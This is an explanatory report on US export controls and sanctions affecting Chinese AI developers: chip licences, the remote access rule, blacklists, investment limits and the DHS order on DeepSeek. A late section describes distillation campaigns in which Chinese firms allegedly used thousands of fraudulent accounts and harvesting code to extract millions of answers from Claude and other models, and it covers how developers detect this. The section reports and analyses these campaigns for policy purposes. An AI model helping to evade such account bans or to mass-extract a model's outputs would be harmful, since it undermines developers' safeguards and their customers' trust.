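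Nvidia's accounts are the best guide to total sales. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed price of $27,000 a chip, that would be about 90,000 H200s, or a tenth of what BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together by May.

Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue, since 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion at the same price. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of them as sales, or the number may be wrong. If it is right, American policy already allows a very large increase in Chinese computing power, and Beijing is holding it back.

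On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason. The company was under heavy pressure at the time. The day before, BIS had announced its remote access rule, on Chinese companies' large-scale use of American chips. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang had stepped down as chief executive the previous week, partly over an affair with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips. He has since returned.

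The January rule itself has not changed. BIS still reviews H200 applications case by case, and Nvidia's halt was the company's own announcement.

### The arguments for and against selling

The administration defends chip sales to China mainly by saying that the chips are generations behind the best ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Kessler argued in January that export controls should change as technology does. Huang has long argued that giving up the Chinese market harms the United States, and supporters of the sales add that selling the chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

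The H200 was one generation behind when BIS made it eligible for export to China, and it is now two behind Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. But a buyer can partly make up for older chips by using more of them. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, so seven H200s can do roughly as much computation as three B200s, though they use more electricity and need more links between chips. BIS expanded its controls in 2023 because it feared that buyers would combine weaker chips in this way. The administration has not explained convincingly why that concern matters less for a chip as powerful as the H200.

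Members of both parties object to the sales. At a House hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but they warned that more American chips could greatly help China's AI industry and military, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

The published licence records shifted the argument to how carefully BIS had checked the buyers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said BIS seemed to have approved licences "with little scrutiny". Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 per cent of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon labels Chinese military companies. The records support his figure, since Tencent,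 Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list and their 272,000 chips make up 31 per cent of the approvals. However, the Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had granted their licences, and its list does not by itself prohibit exports.

The cases of two smaller companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, are more troubling. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, described both as suspected smuggling fronts. BIS had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers although its Beijing office was empty and it had ties to a blacklisted company, according to a New York Times investigation that Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarised. The committee said Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. If these accounts are right, the customer checks in the January rule failed at a fairly basic level.

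Kessler also pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies. BIS replied that several agencies take part in its decisions. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes.

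Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, also thought the figures showed restraint, since BIS had approved only about a quarter of what companies requested. He called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the overall market. That may be true for Nvidia's investors, but the approved chips would matter a great deal to Chinese developers. They would fill about 55 clusters the size of the 16,000-chip cluster Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

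Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from BIS. In December 2025 Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would have given lawmakers 30 days to review any sale of chips at least as capable as the H20 to an adversary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January, despite opposition from within the White House.

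On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he maintained that the company had followed the rules. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

On the day Huang testified, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The act would now ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already refuses these sales, and the act would make that refusal law. H200 sales would still be eligible for case-by-case approval.

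## Can Chinese developers use American chips outside China?

Yes, but since 19 November 2026 large-scale use has generally required a licence. Before then, a Chinese developer could legally rent time on almost any American chip in a foreign data centre, including chips that BIS would not have allowed it to buy. Small-scale renting is still legal. Chinese developers also get American chips through diversion, the transfer of controlled goods from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one, which was illegal before November 2026 and still is.

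### Why renting was legal

Renting computing time on the chips was legal because BIS treated it as a service, not an export of the chips. BIS took that position in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both opinions predate today's large language models.

In May 2025 BIS warned that a data centre might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

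ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, used this freedom in Norway, where its Singapore subsidiary, Spring, rented more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips from the British company Nscale, as Morales (2026) reported in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. If Spring had bought the chips, the seller would have needed a licence. Spring provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filings for an American share sale did not directly mention ByteDance.

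Diversion usually involves a company in a third country that buys servers, supposedly for its own use, and passes them on. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. The servers had gone from suppliers to Singapore and then to Malaysia. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s.

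### How much computing power is involved?

Nobody has a good figure for rented chips. BIS did not quantify the problem when it announced its new rule, EconoTimes noted. Reports of individual deals give some idea of the scale:

- The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.
- The Financial Times reported in the same year that Tencent was using much of a Japanese company's cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka.
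- In March 2026 The Wall Street Journal described a plan to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia for ByteDance.

With the Norwegian cluster, these deals come to roughly 55,000 chips. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so that is equivalent to around 125,000 H100s. The count covers deals that journalists happened to find, and one of them was only a plan. The true total could be much larger.

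In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the best-known estimate of diversion. It put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly press reports about particular sellers and networks, and it is hard to know how many others there were. The Financial Times later examined sales contracts and company filings, interviewed people involved in the trade, and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025.

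Nvidia's sales figures for Singapore are a misleading measure of diversion because many international companies handle their invoices there. Customers with Singapore billing addresses accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, but goods shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 2 per cent.

The estimates of rented and diverted chips shouldn't be added together. They cover different years, and some of the chips that investigators suspect were diverted may have stayed abroad and been rented to Chinese customers.

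### The headquarters rule and the May 2026 guidance

The licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by buying chips through a foreign subsidiary. BIS introduced this restriction in its October 2023 rule. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the provision for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licensing system. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, which left it unclear whether the older headquarters requirement still applied to those chips.

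BIS said on 31 May 2026 that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had not affected the requirement, which came before that rule. But it said that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the regulations did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already held.

This guidance concerned companies receiving chips, so it left renting alone.

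### The remote access rule

BIS announced the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the controversy around Nvidia's change of chief executive.

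BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the supply of chips to data centres, and does not treat renting out a chip as an export. A company needs a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. Direct and indirect access both count, so the requirement still applies if the Chinese customer goes through a reseller.

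In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Under the rule, data centres and chip exporters should also investigate who owns their customers. An operator in Nscale's position therefore could not safely treat Spring as an ordinary Singapore company.

A data centre operator may also have to get a licence. Suppose a German operator buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and a year later decides to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The original sale did not need a licence, but the change of use does, and the operator has to apply. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. It also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, because the usual exemption for products with only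 a small share of American parts is unavailable.

BIS reviews applications case by case, which for the fastest chips is more lenient than its policy on direct sales. An application to sell B200s to a company in Shanghai faces a presumption of denial, but BIS would individually assess an application to supply them to a Norwegian data centre for that company's use. BIS may still refuse most of these applications, but the rule doesn't require it to.

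Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, are broadly exempt. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Large internet companies such as ByteDance need a lot of computing power for recommendations, so the exemption protects a substantial part of their foreign business. It also makes the controls harder to enforce, since a customer can use the same chips to train a language model.

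Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS is relying mainly on these operators' need for more American chips. It may be less sure of its power over chips they imported legally and have not since transferred. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of such existing arrangements contestable.

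Under the rule's text, the restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, and the data centre can be anywhere. The rule allows 90 days for existing computing services and a separate, conditional grace period of 30 days for chips already on their way when it took effect. Some press accounts get these details wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that the restrictions covered data centres in countries under US arms embargoes, and that companies with pending chip sales had 90 days to get licences.

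### How large is 12 million TPP?

A "significant" volume of computing power means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. To find the aggregate, add up the TPP of the chips to which the Chinese customer has access. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre can thus provide access to up to 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. With B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, the limit is 333. The threshold applies to the computing power available to Chinese customers, so a very large data centre can rent them a small part of its capacity without a licence.

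| Cluster | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest H100 rental below the threshold | 757 H100s | 12.0 million | just under 1 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| ByteDance's rental in Norway | over 2,000 B200s | over 72 million | over 6 |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B | up to 16,000 H100s | 253 million | 21 |

The threshold is low enough to catch the rentals that have made the news, but high enough to allow some serious work. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, so 757 H100s could do the same amount of computation in about five months. The Llama model would take them more than four and a half years. A patient developer could therefore train a model of V3's size on rented chips without the provider needing a licence. Training the most capable models of 2026 would probably take far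 too long on that many chips.

A developer might try to rent 700 chips in each of ten places. To prevent this, the rule counts chips in "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten sites working together on one training run would almost certainly count as linked. It is less clear whether sites would count if each ran its own copy of a finished model for different users, so the rule may restrict training more effectively than everyday use.

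BIS's explanation of the rule also leaves unclear whether several Chinese customers at one site are counted separately or together, because it refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. A data centre with 20 small Chinese customers using 50 H100s each would be far below the threshold if BIS counted them separately, and above it if BIS counted them together. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

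Data centres in the United States also appear to fall outside the requirement, even though its text includes the words "wherever located". The requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and delivering a chip from one American company to another inside the United States is none of these. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS control remote access.

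### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. This gives the large American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in Malaysia, who have to wait for a licence before installing the same chips. The exemption does not cover rentals to Chinese companies, so an American data centre in Malaysia is subject to the same 12-million-TPP limit as any other.

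The table shows how the rules fit together.

| Transaction | Licence needed for the chips? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary buys H100s for a site in Norway | Yes, since November 2023 |
| A Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s to rent to that subsidiary for training | Yes, since November 2026 |
| The operator rents it 500 H100s and has no other Chinese customers | No |
| The operator rents it 2,000 H100s only for recommending videos | No |
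| A Malaysian operator buys H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes, since November 2026 |
| An American cloud company sends H100s to its Malaysian site for local customers | No, but the supplier must report |

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions the choice of countries. The Gulf states are not among them, but according to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores older licence requirements for several country groups, one of which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Norway and Japan have no general licence requirement, although Chinese companies have rented large clusters in both. In those two countries, BIS relies on the control over data centres.

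BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could add foreign companies that take part in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily ban them from receiving American exports.

The rule also affects the factories that make and package chips, which must already presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. It gives them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer or its parent company is in a country that now faces a licence requirement. Without this change, a Chinese company might set up a chip designer in Singapore and order its own AI chips from TSMC.

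### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is the best-known suspected case of diversion. It began as part of a Chinese video-game company, separated from it in 2023, and then became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips on, according to Stan.

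Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of local law. Nvidia said at the time that it had looked into the company and found no sign of diversion. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed affiliates to the Entity List, along with a Singapore firm linked to Alibaba.

The suspicions about Megaspeed have different legal implications. If the company was independent and rented chips in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese customers, that was generally legal until November. If its real parent was in China, its suppliers had needed licences since 2023, even for chips that never left Malaysia. If it sent chips to China without a licence, that was diversion. An inspector who found every server in place would have ruled out only diversion.

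BIS's standard of proof is so low that the listings don't establish which account is true. They could still severely damage a business that depends on Nvidia chips, even though no trial is required.

### Can BIS enforce the rule?

Chip rental is harder to detect than smuggling because the chips don't move, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect. The evidence of who uses them is in contracts, payment records and computer logs, mostly held by foreign companies, and the customer may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. BIS's main advantage is that large data centres need a steady supply of new American chips, which gives legitimate operators a strong reason to check their customers. That reason is much weaker for an operator that expects to close within two years.

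Licensing may be slow too. BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff by spring 2026, and it now has to review large rentals to Chinese companies worldwide as well as chip exports to five more countries. Nvidia said approval of its H200 sales to China took more than six months. Data centres with Chinese tenants have 90 days. Unless BIS works much faster than it did on the H200 sales, many will have to choose in February between ending a contract and risking their future supply of chips.

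John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to close loopholes that China had exploited "for years". China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has threatened countermeasures.

South-East Asian governments had begun to act before the rule. In July 2025 Malaysia started requiring a permit for anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips from its territory, with at least 30 days' notice. Singapore has said that it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but that it won't let companies use deception to get around them. It has also moved towards licensing AI data centres. Compute Forecast predicts in *Singapore's AI Data Center Standard* (2026) that this approach will become a template for others. Permits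 and licences like these could give BIS information that it would struggle to collect itself, if the two governments shared it.

By early December the rule had been in force for just over two weeks, too little time to judge its effect on demand for data centres or on rental prices. Existing customers could also keep their chips until February. The most likely effect is a split market, in which Chinese developers pay more for the few large clusters with a licence, while operators who lose Chinese tenants offer the space to others at a discount. How much that hurts an operator will depend on who else wants its chips. Nscale, for example, has since signed deals worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft. The more immediate risk is that Chinese developers such as Zhipu and Moonshot AI will have to delay their releases.

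## What other sanctions does Washington use against Chinese AI companies?

Besides export controls, Washington has a Pentagon blacklist, sanctions for trade-secret theft, orders removing a company's products from government computers, and limits on American investment. These tools mostly cut Chinese AI companies off from American money and government customers. None of them stops an ordinary American business from using a Chinese model. They are also poorly suited to addressing distillation, which American developers have complained loudly about since early 2026.

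### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon names "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of the annual defence act for 2021. The law's definition extends well beyond arms makers to include firms that contribute to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. A firm can qualify by taking part in certain state research programmes or being based in certain industrial zones, if it also does some business in the United States.

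In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers, to its blacklist, along with the robot maker Unitree and the carmaker BYD. Liu (2026) reported in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* that the list grew from 134 names to 188. Tencent had been on it since January 2025. Alibaba and Baidu strongly rejected the designation. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that the deputy defence secretary had told Congress both companies belonged on the list.

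The direct legal effects concern government purchasing. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their goods or services through other suppliers. Alibaba and Baidu had little Pentagon business to lose. The 2027 rule could matter more, because some American software firms build on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and a defence contractor that does so might have to replace them. A listed company can still take American investment, and BIS can still license chips for it, as the H200 approvals for Alibaba and Tencent showed.

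Investors reacted little the day the news came out. Alibaba's shares fell 1.4 per cent in Hong Kong and Baidu's rose 0.5 per cent. The legal experts in Liu's report worried more about the companies' reputations and future limits on American investment.

A company can sue to get off the list. The phone maker Xiaomi won its case against an earlier version of the list in 2021, but in 2025 a federal judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI even though he rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons. To win, Alibaba or Baidu would probably have to defeat every ground for its listing.

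### Trade-secret sanctions and the Ding case

The State Department imposes sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The act applies to foreign companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. For each such company, the president must choose at least five sanctions from a list that includes freezing all the company's property. The act doesn't require a criminal conviction.

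The government first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian businessman and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). On 19 October the State Department applied it to AI, sanctioning five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. One is Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded in 2023. The others are MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator that gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and three entities connected with MiraclePlus.

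Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of these entities' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). They have until 19 January 2027 to complete some transactions that wind down existing business, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). MiraclePlus has more to lose than Zhisuan, which was a small start-up, because MiraclePlus backs many young Chinese technology companies and the sanctions will make it harder to raise American money for them. Other Chinese venture funds now have a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from.

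In Ding's criminal case, prosecutors said he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. A judge later dismissed the espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

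Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. Ordinary trade-secret theft does not, and the sanctions require only the theft. For now, the courts have found that Ding stole from Google but not that he did it for China.

### The order against DeepSeek

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order it had issued in July (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). The order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already have. It covers only DeepSeek, its affiliates and products built on its technology, so this order does not stop agencies from using Alibaba's models. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, however, objected to it as a ban on AI from "Chinese companies", according to Xinhua's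 *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The legal basis is a 2018 law on security risks in federal supply chains. An interagency council investigates a supplier and recommends action. The secretary of homeland security then decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for defence systems, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems, according to Mondaq. The council must find an unacceptable risk to federal systems, but it doesn't have to show that the supplier did anything wrong.

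DHS cited DeepSeek's servers in China and the Chinese government's power to get data from private companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). That is a good reason to keep civil servants off DeepSeek's own app. The order also covers open-weight DeepSeek models that American contractors run on American servers. The data argument is weaker there, since the data need not go to China, and DHS relies more on its warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

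Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to ask for an exception. Counting from its release date of 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public heard about the order. The agencies presumably knew earlier, but their contractors may not have.

DeepSeek probably loses little revenue from the order, since it gives its main models away and the US government was never a large customer. The order may matter more as a signal to cautious private buyers, although it does not bind them.

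AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters story from 21 November, reported that the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The story did not name a department or include a draft. The rule would be broader than the DHS order, which does not cover private companies. Companies could find it hard to comply, because they may not know that software they buy runs on a modified Chinese model. Compliance would be easier if the rule covered only models that companies chose themselves.

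### Limits on American investment

The Treasury has two restrictions on investment. The older one, the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (NS-CMIC), bars Americans from buying publicly traded shares in certain companies in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors. The Treasury added SenseTime in December 2021, while the company was selling shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, then completed it without American investors. A few days later the Treasury added the facial-recognition companies Megvii, CloudWalk and Yitu.

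A newer Treasury rule, in force since January 2025, covers private deals such as venture capital. It bans Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. It also sets limits based on the total number of operations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁵ operations, the investment is banned.
- Above 10²³ operations, the investor must notify the Treasury.
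- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the ban starts at 10²⁴.

A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters in use at once, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An American venture fund could therefore have invested in the developer of a model like V3 if the fund notified the Treasury. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and American investors could not invest in a Chinese company that trained a model of that size.

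The rule generally exempts publicly traded shares. Once a developer such as Zhipu goes public in Hong Kong, Americans whom the rule might have barred from investing privately can buy its shares, unless the company is also on the NS-CMIC list. Both restrictions also matter less when Chinese developers can raise money elsewhere, as Zhipu did.

### What American developers say about distillation

In a memo on 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on competition with China that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from those models for training (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*).

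Eleven days later Anthropic published figures. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

MiniMax accounted for about 80 per cent of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 1 per cent. Anthropic said it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

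In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). The agencies said distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also said Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

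The word "core" is probably too strong. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. Toner heads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and used to sit on OpenAI's board. The agencies wrote of "billions of tokens" taken from American models, but even 10 billion would be less than a thousandth of the data DeepSeek used to train V3.

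But small amounts of the right data can be very useful. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples in one late stage of training its R1 model. By that standard, 150,000 good answers from Claude would be a substantial addition, and 13 million would be an enormous one. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the answers they used or how much those answers improved their models.

Anthropic also has a stake in the argument. It supports chip controls, and it used its findings to argue that Chinese progress does not show the controls have failed. Outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts to particular companies.

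The accused companies have said little. None of the three had replied publicly to Anthropic's findings when TechInformed reported them. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the OpenAI memo, according to The News. DeepSeek's researchers had said earlier, when *Nature* reviewed their R1 paper in 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had absorbed AI-written text from the web. The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusations in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

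Critics also point out that American developers trained their models on material from the web, often without permission. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* replies that website owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government's security interest does not depend on which companies behaved better. That is reasonable, but the case for sanctions then depends on how much distillation helps the Chinese military, which is even harder to measure than how much it helps DeepSeek.

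### Company safeguards and government action

So far the companies have done most of the work to prevent distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It says it has built systems to detect distillation, tightened its checks on new accounts, shared warning signs with other developers, and started working to make Claude's answers less useful for training rival models. It is unclear whether such safeguards have delayed any Chinese model. They can also be too strict, as Toner warned, because a system that blocks suspicious customers will block some honest ones.

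The government has mainly gathered and shared information. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios sent his memo on Chinese copying to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. The White House also planned to help American companies coordinate their defences. The September advisory named the suspected companies but did not penalise them. In Congress, a proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the bill clarify how distillation relates to trade-secret theft.

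### Why export law fits distillation poorly

Export law was designed for things that move from a seller to a buyer. Paid access to an AI model, like chip rental, is a service. The customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on the developer's servers.

An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that if BIS treated access to a model as a transfer of the model because customers can distil it, this would be hard to reconcile with the existing rules. Those rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can work out some of the code from the program. Distillation is similar, since it slowly and imperfectly reconstructs something the developer has not handed over.

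Another theory is that the answers themselves could be controlled. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to make one might count. In 2026 the government tried to control foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, partly because their answers could help with cyberattacks. Lawfare found it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export at all. Even if the theory works for answers about cyberattacks, it would not cover most of what a distiller wants, such as a million good solutions to ordinary programming problems, which are valuable training data but need not contain controlled information.

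Another problem is that export law puts the duty to get a licence, and the main risk of punishment, on the supplier. In a distillation case, the supplier is the American developer, which is the victim and usually doesn't know who the customer is. A licence requirement would add little to Anthropic's existing refusal to sell to Chinese companies.

### Other legal options

Trade-secret law is not much more useful against distillation. Mondaq explains that it lets people buy a product on the open market and study how it works, and the answers a model gives paying customers are not secret. LawAI concludes that distillation as American developers describe it is "very unlikely" to support a successful claim. Toner considers a claim more plausible if a rival used distillation to recreate a developer's private training data. The sanctions used in the Ding case also require stolen trade secrets, so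 they may not cover distillation, which collects answers the company chose to sell rather than internal documents like those Ding copied.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, looks more promising. It doesn't normally cover a customer who merely breaks the terms of service, but it might cover one who used false identities to get past a ban. It would be hard to enforce, though, because China is very unlikely to hand over its AI researchers for trial.

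That leaves sanctions based on national security. Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List, since the existing evidence probably meets its standard of proof. If that failed, the president could declare an emergency and forbid American cloud companies from supplying the listed developers with computing power for AI training. The last step would be to freeze the developers' American assets and ban nearly all business with them.

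The Entity List is the easiest of these to use, but it would probably do little to stop distillation. Z.ai's engineers kept using American models after the company was listed, and the agencies named it in September. An emergency order could do much more because it could also punish the middlemen who resell access, but it would carry a greater risk of retaliation, particularly through China's controls on minerals.

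| Tool | Who runs it | Legal effect | AI companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military companies list | Pentagon | Bars them from Pentagon contracts | Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Unitree |
| Trade-secret sanctions | State Department, with the Treasury | Americans may not buy significant stakes or debt | Zhisuan, MiraclePlus |
| Supply-chain order | DHS, for civilian agencies | Agencies must stop buying and remove products | DeepSeek |
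| NS-CMIC list | Treasury | Americans may not buy publicly traded shares | SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk, Yitu |
| Outbound investment rule | Treasury | Bans some private investments and requires notice of others | Developers of military or surveillance AI, or of very large models |
| Disclosure rule (under consideration) | Not announced | American companies would have to disclose use of Chinese models | None yet |
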